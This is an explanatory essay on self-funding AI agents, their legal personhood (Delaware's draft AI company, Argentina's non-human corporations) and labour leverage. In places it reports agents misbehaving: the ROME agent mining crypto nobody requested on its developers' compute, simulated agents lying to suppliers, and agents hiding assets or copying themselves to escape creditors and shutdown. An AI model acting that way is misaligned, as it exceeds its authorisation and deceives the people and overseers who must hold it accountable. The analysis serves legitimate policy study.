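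News coverage followed in March 2026, and Axios' headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, claimed more than the paper does. The agent was still running on the team's rented servers, and *Let It Flow* does not report that the agent kept or spent any coins. So ROME is good evidence that an agent can start a money-making activity nobody requested, but not that an agent can pay its running costs from the proceeds.

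The ROME case shows a gap in the survival arithmetic. ROME's developers were paying for the processors, so the mining cost the agent nothing. An agent that steals its compute has almost no running costs (C) to cover, so even a tiny income would leave it with a surplus.

### A simulated fleet that copies itself

No agent in these trials earned enough to pay for a copy. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) tested copying in a simulation, because a trial on real servers would have been slow and expensive. Their software runs servers that share freely licensed videos. Each server holds Bitcoin and rents its own machine for €98 a month. Every twelve hours it follows a few fixed rules, without a language model. It renews its lease when less than thirty days remain. It starts a copy if it would still have enough money for about ninety days afterwards.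 Just before it expires, it sends its remaining money to the richest surviving server.

In one run, the researchers gave a single server €10,000 and no income. Through copying, the fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153. Copying did not increase the fleet's total running time. At €3.27 a day, €10,000 pays for about 3,060 days of one server, or an average of about 93 days for each of the 33.

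In another run the servers received an income, and the fleet survived for all 510 simulated days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. But the income came from the researchers, who set it at up to ten times the rent because their test network lost about half of all payments. Even after those losses, the servers received several times what they needed. Under these conditions, servers that kept smaller reserves copied themselves about 50% faster and were no more likely to die when the income paused. Dogariu and Pouwelse suspect that longer pauses would favour servers with larger reserves.

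The simulation shows that software can rent, pay and copy without help, but not whether anyone would pay for the service. Storage on the fleet costs about €241 per terabyte a month, roughly ten times the commercial price, so its most likely customers are people whose material other hosts refuse to store.

The fleet also has something close to an owner. Every server checks for new code once a minute and runs whatever it finds, so whoever controls the code can redirect or stop the whole fleet. Dogariu and Pouwelse want to replace this control with a vote among users.

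### How an agent can lose its owner

An agent can lose its owner without doing anything wrong. Someone might release it deliberately. Hyperdimensional reports meeting people, some well funded, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they're convinced software can't be dangerous. Other owners might simply lose interest. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a hypothetical engineer who gives a freelance coding agent $50 and walks away. The agent wins a $40 job and keeps running.

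An agent can also outlive its owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes a family that has a death certificate, a will and a court order but cannot reach the dead man's agent, which is still trading. Control can also be lost when an owner loses the secret key, or when an online organisation that owns an agent falls apart because its members stop voting. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild. Nobody checks a feral agent's work any more, so its behaviour can drift towards whatever covers its running costs. The paper's scenes are fictional, but lost keys and absent owners are ordinary events.

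Hu and Fangting also argue that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but cannot die, because anyone can revive it years later by topping up its wallet. Their claim depends on where the agent runs. In Dogariu and Pouwelse's fleet, a server that expires before passing on its Bitcoin loses the money for good.

Some agents will only look ownerless. Pearson describes a shell company that owns an agent on paper but has nothing for a court to seize. Qu and colleagues set out three ways to divide the earnings of a family of agents. Each copy could keep everything it earns. All the copies could share one wallet with the developer, who could then stop them by withdrawing the money. Or each copy could keep what it needs and pass part of the surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the versions that pay the developer to come first, since they give someone a reason to build them. A person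 would then collect the profits of an agent that nobody seems to run, so the owner would escape control more than the agent would.

### What an ownerless agent still has to buy

Hu and Fangting write of infrastructure that nobody can shut down, but a court could act through the suppliers that a self-funding agent has to pay, since most of them are firms that have to obey courts. The court would struggle to punish the agent itself if it had no owner.

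| What the agent needs | Who usually supplies it | What the supplier can do | Where this falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | An AI developer or hosting firm | Close the account | The agent may be able to run a freely downloadable model |
| Compute | A cloud company | End the rental | Other countries and private machines |
| Usable money | Banks, exchanges and stablecoin issuers | Freeze funds or refuse to exchange them | Some cryptocurrencies have no issuer |
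| Customers | Freelance sites and online shops | Ban the account | A person can lend the agent an account |
| Physical work | Human contractors | Refuse the job | They may not know who is hiring them |

Pearson points out that compute, hardware and energy all come from people who sell them for human money under human law. Even a currency that agents invented would be useless to them unless they could exchange it for these things. Hu and Fangting concede something similar when they list ways to contain a feral agent, which include having stablecoin issuers freeze its money and websites stop listing it.

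Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread itself across several providers and countries, so central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot rule them out. Their condition for survival is that copies start faster than companies remove them. This condition is most reliable when removals are independent, which they often won't be. Dogariu and Pouwelse's fleet rents every server from the same marketplace, so a single decision there could end the whole fleet. A fleet spread over ten providers would be much safer, but only if it could afford them.

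Pressure can work without every supplier's cooperation, because each refusal raises the agent's costs. The route-planning agent, for example, just breaks even at $1.25 a plan. If its cheapest cloud provider turns it away and the next one charges $100 a month more, its $1,200 will be gone in a year. Rules that require agents to identify themselves would make hiding even more expensive.

This pressure falls hardest on agents with thin margins, which would include most of the honest ones. Hyperdimensional expects many self-sovereign agents to turn to crime because it can pay better, and argues that banning them all would push even more of them into it. Qu and colleagues add that even rare agents can do a lot of damage, as early malware did. A rise in cloud prices would hardly affect an agent running on stolen compute. The owners of the machines it uses are best placed to stop it, but they may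 not know about it until a firewall raises an alarm, as Alibaba's did with ROME.

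## Whether the law lets an AI own property and run a company

The route-planning agent in the last section kept $1,200 in its own wallet, but no court would treat the money as its property, because no country treats an AI system as a legal person. But a company is a legal person, and an AI agent can run one. Proposals in Delaware and Argentina would write that arrangement into law, while keeping a human or another company behind the agent.

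### What personhood and limited liability do

Humans have legal personhood automatically, and a company gets it by registering. When the delivery company rents its depot, the company itself is the tenant, so the lease continues if one of the owners dies or sells their share. The landlord knows whose money is available to pay the rent, and an owner's personal creditors generally can't seize the company's vans.

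Limited liability protects the owners in turn. Suppose one of the vans injures a cyclist, a court awards $3 million, and the company is uninsured and has only $400,000. The cyclist can take the $400,000, but not the owners' houses. This rule lets people invest in businesses they don't watch every day. It also leaves part of the risk with people like the cyclist, who, unlike a bank, never agreed to bear it.

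An agent with neither protection can control money without owning it. If someone steals the key to its wallet, the agent can't sue the thief. It can't enforce a lease, and a landlord who rents it a shop has nobody to sue for unpaid rent. Andon Labs therefore signed the lease for Luna's shop and employs the clerks. A friendly human could hold an agent's assets informally, but the law would treat them as that person's property, so that person's creditors or divorcing spouse could claim them.

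### A company with no members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already offer software a way round this. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC), called members, can arrange its management almost as they like in a contract called the operating agreement. In Bayern's scheme, someone sets up an LLC as its only member, puts money into it, and commits it in the operating agreement to follow a particular program's decisions. The member then withdraws. The LLC now has no members, but it still owns the money and can make contracts, and the program directs how it uses these rights without gaining any of its own.

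One obstacle is that a widely copied model law dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replied that the operating agreement can change this rule. Two LLCs could also become each other's only member before the human leaves, so neither is ever without a member.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. The 90-day period makes most sense as time for heirs to find a new member after a death, and a judge could reasonably refuse to let software use it to control a company with no members. An operating agreement is also an odd concept when nobody who agreed to it is left. Even if Bayern is right about the statutes, a bank may refuse an account to a company that can't name a human owner, and a legislature could close the gap with one sentence. Bayern's scheme is best treated as an untested legal theory.

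The idea gained a wider audience in 2023, when Daniel Gervais and John Nay published *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* in *Science*. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) summarise the essay as arguing that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge, which is a weaker claim than that the law allows it.

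Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez now want the law to recognise AI-run companies openly. They argue that a ban would fail and drive the activity offshore, whereas a registered company gives courts a defined entity to order damages from. Both have a stake in the idea. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing Delaware's framework with industry, and Patibanda-Sanchez, as Delaware's Secretary of State, would chair the committee that admits the companies.

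### Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). It could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. An AI agent would manage the AIC, and a single member would own it. An AIC that lost its member would dissolve, regardless of its operating agreement. One AIC also couldn't be the member of another, so both of Bayern's routes would be closed to this type of company.

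The member doesn't have to be human. Only a Delaware entity, such as a corporation or an LLC, could apply to the trial, so every AIC in it would belong to another company. The applicant would have to name a human contact, disclose past convictions and judgments, and show that it had enough capital of its own, which should keep out empty shell companies. It would also have to list the rules it wanted waived, explain how it would wind the business down, and swear that it could switch the agent off. A committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, would normally decide within 30 days, and nobody could appeal. The committee couldn't waive criminal or consumer-protection law.

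The draft leaves the Secretary of State to set the minimum capital. An AIC would need at least that much in cash or something close to it, and its assets would have to exceed its debts by more than that minimum. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with $250,000 of debts would need more than $350,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or close to it. An AIC would also have to be able to pay its debts as they fell due.

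In return, the member wouldn't be liable for the AIC's debts, unless it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or let it trade outside its stated purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that this protection would be a company's incentive to take part. But the draft also requires the member to top up the AIC whenever its capital falls short, and lets creditors enforce that duty. If a court ordered an AIC to pay $2 million for an injury, the AIC would be short of capital and, on a literal reading of the draft, the member would have to cover the loss it was supposed to be shielded from. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the legal scholar Ann Lipton has also questioned whether owners would get the intended protection.

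The agent would have to document every action in a signed record. The company behind it would have to keep the records for at least two years after its trial ended, and the state could inspect them. The draft also presumes that an agent knows anything it can work out from its training, and that it intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. This would help anyone suing for fraud, which usually depends on what the defendant knew. Some agents in Andon Labs' simulated year of trading lied to their suppliers. A real supplier cheated by an AIC could ask for its records, and wouldn't have to prove that software can know or intend anything.

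The public would see much less, because the draft exempts the records companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, considers this the proposal's big transparency question.

Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose:

- who its member is, and its registration number
- that the member has some protection from liability
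- that Delaware doesn't endorse the business
- when the trial ends, and where to complain
- that any dispute will go to Delaware's Court of Chancery.

An AIC could test its business only with other entities, not with individuals. If the delivery company became an AIC, it could carry parcels for an incorporated shop but not for a household, and on a literal reading it couldn't hire a self-employed courier. This would keep the public out of the trial, but the trial would then provide little evidence about how AI-run companies treat consumers or workers.

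The Secretary of State could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe it was breaking the law, deceiving people, exceeding its approved purpose or harming residents. The participant could appeal to the committee, whose decision would be final. Banking is the only business that the draft rules out. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, the lawyer conceded that it could but doubted that any company would try. Zeberkiewicz also suggested that agents could file lawsuits, but under the draft only the member can start a case to enforce the AIC's rights.

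Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after starting, and the whole act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it. To pass, the bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of both houses. Quinn reports that nobody had introduced it as of 19 November 2026, and Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

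Delaware has a financial reason to persist. Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees from companies registered there bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. That helps explain why a state might offer owners the kind of legal choice that Pistor describes. An AIC would give its owner a company without human managers and perhaps some protection from the company's debts. It would give the agent almost no independence, because the owner could dissolve the company at any time.

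### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

President Javier Milei's proposal sounded bolder. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, in a June 2026 *Financial Times* article he defended a plan for companies that AI agents would run with little or no direct human intervention. These companies would have the same limited liability as any other. According to El Cronista, Argentina's existing law requires every company to have people behind it, either directly or through another company that humans represent.

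The bill that Milei's government had sent to Congress on 29 May would require more human involvement than the article suggested. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that human shareholders would be optional. But even the most autonomous type of company, modelled on online organisations that run on blockchain software, would need a human representative to sign for it. It would also need a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply, and a promoter (the person who sets it up) with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

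That last safeguard is weak because the promoter's liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered, so it doesn't cover the years of trading that follow. From then on, the company must pay for any harm its software causes out of its own assets. Its administrators, who must be human and appear in a public register, are liable for their own deliberate wrongdoing or abuse of their powers. Someone hurt by a decision that no administrator made or understood might therefore be able to sue only the company.

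Critics in Argentina focused on this gap. According to Diario Judicial's *¿Quién responde cuando una sociedad automatizada daña?* (2026), the hardest legal problem is how to attribute intention, responsibility and proof when a business has no human operators. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, told senators in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Progress then stalled until committee debate restarted in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). Senator Daniel Bensusán still objected that nobody would answer for the harm (La Arena, 2026, *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA*).

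The government conceded this point. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced an amendment requiring a responsible party behind every automated company. El Día concludes that this rules out companies with no human involvement. But by Bullrich's account, the board would need at least one competent legal person able to control the automated systems, and a legal person can be another company. Whether a human is always responsible will depend on how the final text treats companies that sit on other companies' boards. A separate bill, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, combines automated companies with rules on human responsibility and on identifying the real owners. As of 20 August, the government's bill was still in a Senate committee.

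### Harari's objections and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei's article in the same newspaper, and Milei replied on 18 June in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026).

Harari's main objection was that an AI system can't go to prison for breaking the law, as a human executive can, so it might take risks that a human would avoid. Milei said this contradicted Harari's claim that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI, which would do anything to avoid it. If that were true, Milei argued, an AI would have more to lose than an executive and should be more careful. But an AI that would do anything to avoid bankruptcy might also hide its money or lie to its creditors, in which case Harari's two claims are compatible.

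Milei had a stronger argument about assets. If AI-run businesses are riskier, the people they harm have more need of an identifiable pot of money to claim against, and a registered company provides one. This is a good reason to prefer a registered company to an unregistered agent with a wallet, but a weaker reason to prefer an AI-run company to one with human managers, since victims of a human-run company can also claim against its assets and can sometimes sue the managers too. Registration doesn't ensure that the company has any money, so Delaware's draft includes capital rules meant to ensure that it does.

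Harari warned that AI systems would be very good at finding gaps in the law. Milei replied that humans do this too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the accounting fraud at Enron. He added that an AI-run company would face the same penalties as any other. This answers the claim that loopholes are a new problem, but not the worry about how quickly AI systems could find them. A legislature that takes a year to close a gap can cope with a few clever lawyers much more easily than with thousands of agents testing every clause at once.

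Harari also feared that these companies would gain political influence, for instance by donating to politicians. Milei doesn't mention donations in his reply, but he assumes in his other answers that the state will keep enforcing its rules against these companies, and a rich company could use donations to get those rules changed. Argentina has allowed companies to donate to election campaigns since 2019. Human-owned companies can buy influence in the same way, but their owners are at least voters and taxpayers who have to live under the result.

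On concentrated economic power, Milei expects AI to make it easier to start a business and so to produce smaller firms. That claim depends more on the economics of firm size than on AI's legal status. He also argued that companies must compete with one another, while only governments hold a monopoly of power.

Finally, they argued about the Dutch East India Company, which Milei had first raised as a comparison. Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, then ruled the region as a private empire. Milei replied that it could do this only because the state had lent it an army and the right to make treaties, whereas a court could dissolve an AI-run company. The company's charter supports his point, but the Dutch state granted the charter because the company was useful, and Argentina's government hopes that AI companies will be useful too.

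### Whether bankruptcy can deter an agent

Much of Milei's case depends on the threat of bankruptcy. Suppose an agent that cares only about money runs the delivery company. It can save $4,000 by skipping a brake inspection, but skipping it creates a 5% chance of a crash that does $1 million of harm. These figures are invented.

| What a crash would cost the decision-maker | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Does skipping pay? |
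|---|---|---|---|
| A rich owner pays for all the harm | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | No |
| The company loses everything it has, $50,000 | $50,000 | $2,500 | Yes |
| The agent has already moved $40,000 out of reach | $10,000 | $500 | Yes |
| The company loses $50,000 and future profits worth $200,000 | $250,000 | $12,500 | No |
| The same, but a new company can take over the business for $1,000 | $51,000 | $2,550 | Yes |

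The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Milei is right that human-run companies have this problem too. But human managers also risk prison and their careers, and many would feel guilty about a crash. Starting again is also slow for them and easy to notice. An agent could copy itself to a new server and have a new wallet within minutes, which makes the table's last row far more realistic for software.

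How much an agent would leave behind depends on the business. The delivery company can't take its depot, vans or permits with it, and its customers might not trust a new name. A firm that sells route plans online would lose little except its reputation. Courts can reverse transfers made to cheat creditors, but only if they can find the recipient and make it pay.

Delaware's draft adds another barrier. An AIC couldn't pay its member if that would leave it short of capital, and if it did, creditors could pursue the member for the difference. This works because the member is a company that a court can reach. One of Bayern's memberless companies would have no member to pursue, so the threat of bankruptcy would be weakest for the most independent agents.

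The threat also works only if the agent cares about survival. Zhang and Shang's simulated agents almost stopped giving each other energy once running out of it no longer mattered, which suggests that agents can respond strongly to such a threat. But those agents couldn't move their energy somewhere safe or start again under another name. Other agents may have no reason to care about survival. If an owner tells an agent to maximise this year's profit, the company's bankruptcy next year doesn't count against that goal. And a company already close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, so a big gamble can look attractive when its creditors most need it to be careful.

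Bankruptcy can deter an AI-run company that has valuable assets it can't move, or a solvent owner whom creditors can pursue. It would do much less to deter an agent that keeps its money in a crypto wallet and can move to another server.

### Bans on personhood and the case for AI-run corporations

Some American states, by contrast, have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. Utah passed one in 2024 that forbids its government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants or the weather. Both lists suggest that legislators were worried about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and lakes as well as about software.

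The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but in 2020 it decided that AI systems didn't need legal personality. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Harari against Milei and wrote that agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, according to The Next Web.

The state bans may do little to stop AI-run companies. Idaho and Utah refuse to treat an AI as a person, but in an AIC the company is the person and the agent only manages it. American states also usually accept that a company's internal affairs follow the law of the state where it registered. A Delaware AIC doing business in Utah could therefore argue that it wasn't asking Utah to recognise an AI as a person. To stop such companies, a state would have to require human managers, or refuse to let companies without them do business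 there.

The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a more careful case than Milei's for AI-run corporations. Their paper, *How to Count AIs*, starts from the problem that it can be hard to tell which agent caused a harm. A human defendant has one body and usually stays the same person until the trial, but an agent can run as a thousand copies, merge its work with that of other agents, or disappear when a task ends. Courts need to know which human is behind the harm. To influence the agents directly, they also need to identify a unit that lasts long enough to respond to rewards and penalties.

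Arbel, Salib and Goldstein propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person run by AI systems. A victim could sue the A-corp without having to work out which copy of which model made the decision. They also expect the agents in charge to sort themselves into groups with shared interests, because if a careless copy can make the A-corp lose its assets, the others have a reason to keep that copy away from the accounts. The law therefore wouldn't need a theory of what makes two copies the same agent.

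Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI system that can't own anything or enforce a contract has little to lose from a conflict with people who might switch it off, so both sides may be tempted to strike first. If it could trade, keep its earnings and rely on the courts, it would have something to gain from peace. Their argument covers only basic rights of property, contract and compensation for harm. It applies to future systems with goals of their own, which today's shopkeeping agents may not have.

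These arguments improve on Milei's by explaining why an agent might want to keep a company solvent, but they still depend on the agent having no better place to put its money. If an agent can hold assets both in an A-corp and in an anonymous wallet, it can use the company for contracts and the wallet for savings, and a victim will be able to recover money only from the company. Property rights are intended to make AI agents peaceful, but they would also let the agents build up wealth legally. If AI systems can earn more than people and never die, they could eventually become the largest owners of capital.

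## Labour: what workers can withhold when agents can replace them

AI systems own nothing yet, and the people who own businesses still have to hire other people. That need gives workers three kinds of power. A delivery company's couriers can hold out for higher pay. Its bookkeeper can refuse to hide an accident from the insurer, or can report it. And workers across a country can threaten enough disruption to win political rights, as they did in much of Europe during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Agents could weaken all three, even if wages never fell.

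### What a strike costs the owners

Suppose agents, and the machines they control, can cover a fraction s of the couriers' work during a strike. If output is the sum of what people and machines do, the company loses a fraction 1 − s of its output during the strike. It delivers nothing if s = 0, and nine parcels in ten if s = 0.9.

The owners have to pay to cover the couriers' work, which gives the couriers some protection. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company normally takes in $20,000 a day and pays forty couriers $200 each, or $8,000 in total. Hiring driverless vans to do all the couriers' work would cost $12,000 a day.

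| Share of work covered (s) | Sales lost | Hire of vans | Wages saved | Daily cost of the strike to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $0 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 0.9 | $2,000 | $10,800 | $8,000 | $4,800 |
| 1 | $0 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

Even if the vans cover all the couriers' work, the strike costs the owners $4,000 a day, because the vans cost more than the couriers. The couriers can use that gap to bargain for higher pay, but only up to $300 a day each. Above that, the owners would save money by hiring the vans for good. If the price of the vans fell to $8,000 a day, a strike would cost the owners nothing, and the couriers would have no leverage over their pay even if they all kept their jobs.

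Agents can therefore weaken workers before they replace any of them, which gives workers a reason to bargain over AI early. Hollywood's screenwriters did this in 2023, when they struck for 148 days and won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI. But when a contract expires, the terms of the next one depend on how much of the work agents can do by then.

### Why wages could hold up while leverage disappears

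In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, asks what happens to pay once machines can do any job at some price. In the model, either people or a certain amount of compute can do each kind of work. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point where that amount is finite for every kind of work, including physical and social work. A machine therapist, for example, might need an enormous but finite amount. The model also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

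Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's examples include producing energy and delivering goods. Other work, such as live performance or hospitality, is supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow without more of it. As compute becomes plentiful, machines take on all the bottleneck work, since a fixed number of people would otherwise limit growth. People may keep some of the supplementary work indefinitely.

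Once machines can do a job, the cost of the compute they would need caps the worker's pay. Suppose an hour of a courier's work would take 5 units of compute, and each unit could produce $4 of output elsewhere. An employer will pay the courier up to $20 an hour, and will use a machine if the wage is higher. Pay doesn't fall to zero, because the courier's work frees compute for other uses. Performers and hotel staff who haven't been replaced must also earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, or machines would take their work too.

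The labour share can still shrink to almost nothing. In the simplest case, machines do some of every kind of work. Let Q be the amount of compute in the economy, and let H be the amount it would take to replace everyone's work. Output is then proportional to Q + H, and the labour share is H / (Q + H). In the next table, which again uses invented figures, H is 100 and each unit of compute produces $1.

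| Compute (Q) | Total output | Total wages | Labour share | Output lost if everyone strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% | 1% |

Wages are the same in every row, but the damage from a general strike falls from disastrous to minor. The earlier strike formula applies here, with s equal to Q / (Q + H). Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but "In the AGI world, we would not be missed."

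That world may be some way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^16 calculations a second and that all the world's computers together manage about 10^21. Eight billion brains would then have about 80,000 times the computing power of all those computers. The comparison is crude because a machine may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below what workers earned before AI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they did before, they would produce as much as they used to. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must be earning at least that much. This floor applies to workers as a group, but a particular worker's pay can fall sharply when machines take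 over the last task that only people with that skill could do, especially if progress comes from sudden advances in AI rather than a gradual increase in compute.

In a published reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt several of the assumptions behind this result. People in the zone would need land, minerals and energy, and demand from machines might raise their prices. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails in that case, but expects AI to increase the supply of these resources. The result also compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute at all, so wages could fall from today's level without breaking the guarantee. Thompson and colleagues doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers.

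Restrepo's model assumes that employers pay workers what their work adds to output. Thompson and colleagues' most serious objection is that the shareholders of AI firms could gain enough political power to change how the economy divides its income. Workers whose strikes no longer hurt anyone would struggle to resist that change, so their loss of leverage could push wages below what the model predicts.

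They also think the change could take a long time. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would still make financial sense for decades, even if automation costs halved every year. In the strike example, the vans might stay more expensive than the couriers for a long while.

### What a falling labour share does to wages

The labour share was falling long before AI agents existed. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that it dropped from 67.8% to 58.4% in the United States between 1987 and 2019. Economists have blamed technology, globalisation, weaker unions, an ageing population and the growth of dominant firms. The figures stop in 2019, so they don't measure the effect of agents.

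Autor and Kausik argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. The average hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If workers get 60% of an hourly output of $100, they earn $60. If automation cuts their share to 55% but raises output to $115, they earn $63.25. For any given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at a particular labour share, and Autor and Kausik estimate that the actual share was above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) raises the average wage by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

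These estimates describe modest changes in economies that needed a lot of human work, so they are weak evidence about a labour share close to zero. They also assume competition. If the share fell because dominant firms kept more of the money, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall with it. Particular workers can also lose even when the average wage rises.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, give an exact condition for total labour income to collapse. Close to full automation, income from work in their model is proportional to

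(1 − β) × a^θ × h

where β is the share of tasks that machines do, and a measures how much AI helps people with the tasks that remain. The exponent θ sets how strongly that help counts, and h captures the effect of having more capital, workers and artificial labour. Displacement shrinks the first term, while growth in the other two can make up for it. Labour income falls to zero if, and only if, the cumulative gap between the rate of displacement and the combined growth of the other two terms increases without limit.

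For example, if the tasks left to people shrink by 10% a year and the other terms together grow by 7%, labour income falls by about 3% a year and halves roughly every 23 years. If the other terms together grow by 10%, labour income holds steady, even as machines come close to doing every task.

Edhan and Hellman's model allows a collapse that Restrepo's rules out, mainly because the two models treat displaced workers differently. In Restrepo's model, a displaced courier can keep delivering parcels alongside the machines and be paid what the machines would cost. In Edhan and Hellman's, human work counts for less and less as automation spreads, and employers can't go back to the old way of working. Restrepo's assumption seems more realistic for a courier with a van, who can always undercut a machine. Edhan and Hellman's fits work where the whole system has changed, such as a warehouse with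 no aisles wide enough for people.

Edhan and Hellman also point out that owners need workers' savings. Part of these savings helps finance new machines, so automation that ruins workers could run short of funds. They use "breakaway" for the point where income from machines can pay for further automation, which an economy could reach while people still did some of the work. Until then, workers' savings are another check that operates without anyone organising it.

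### Work that still needs people

Most jobs combine several tasks, and an agent that can do nearly all of them may still be unable to do the job alone. Edhan and Hellman show how much this matters near full automation. If machines can do 90% of all tasks, and a job has five essential tasks drawn independently from all tasks, the chance that machines can do all five is 0.9^5, or 59%, so 41% of such jobs still need a person. If machines can do 99% of tasks, only about 5% of such jobs do. Pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or even rise while the total paid to workers falls towards zero. The few people still working could then hurt the owners by striking, but the owners could easily afford to pay for their loyalty.

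Software development is a good place to look for these bottlenecks, because agents already write much of the code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete code as people type raised the number of saved changes by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and finished releases by 30%.

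Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still have to do after the code is written, such as reviewing it and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and this human work. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value well below 1 means that the two mostly have to grow together. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or customers hadn't found them yet.

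Bottlenecks like these increase the output that a strike can stop. Suppose machines contribute 90% of a firm's work and people 10%, and 80% of the people walk out. If machines could replace them perfectly, output would fall by 8%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, output under a standard production formula would be (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2^−3)^(−1/3), or 42% of normal, a fall of 58%. If everyone walked out, output would stop. This is only an illustration, since an estimate for software may not apply to other work, but it shows why the simple 1 − s formula can badly underestimate how much output a few indispensable workers could stop. In Edhan and Hellman's own production formula, human and artificial labour are much easier to substitute for each other, with an elasticity above 1.

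But the reviewers' position isn't secure, because models could learn to review code too. Demirer and colleagues accept that the bottleneck will ease if AI writes code that needs less checking, or takes over more of the later stages. Their data covers 2022 to 2026, so it includes early tools as well as recent agents.

Some work may need a human by definition. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is what the audience pays to see. Restrepo replies to arguments of this kind that enough quality can make up for the missing human touch. Few parents, for instance, would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor. His argument is more convincing for medicine than for football. But even if footballers keep their jobs, a strike by them would stop matches without cutting off the electricity supply. Labour could remain a check on the whole economy only if people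 kept some of the bottleneck work, and Restrepo expects machines to take all of it.

### Refusing and exposing wrongful orders

Workers don't need rare skills to refuse an order or expose it. Even a dispatcher whom the company could replace within a day can report that it sends out vans with bad brakes, because the dispatcher sees the repair log. Replacing the dispatcher with an agent saves the company a wage, but it also leaves one fewer person who could report the problem.

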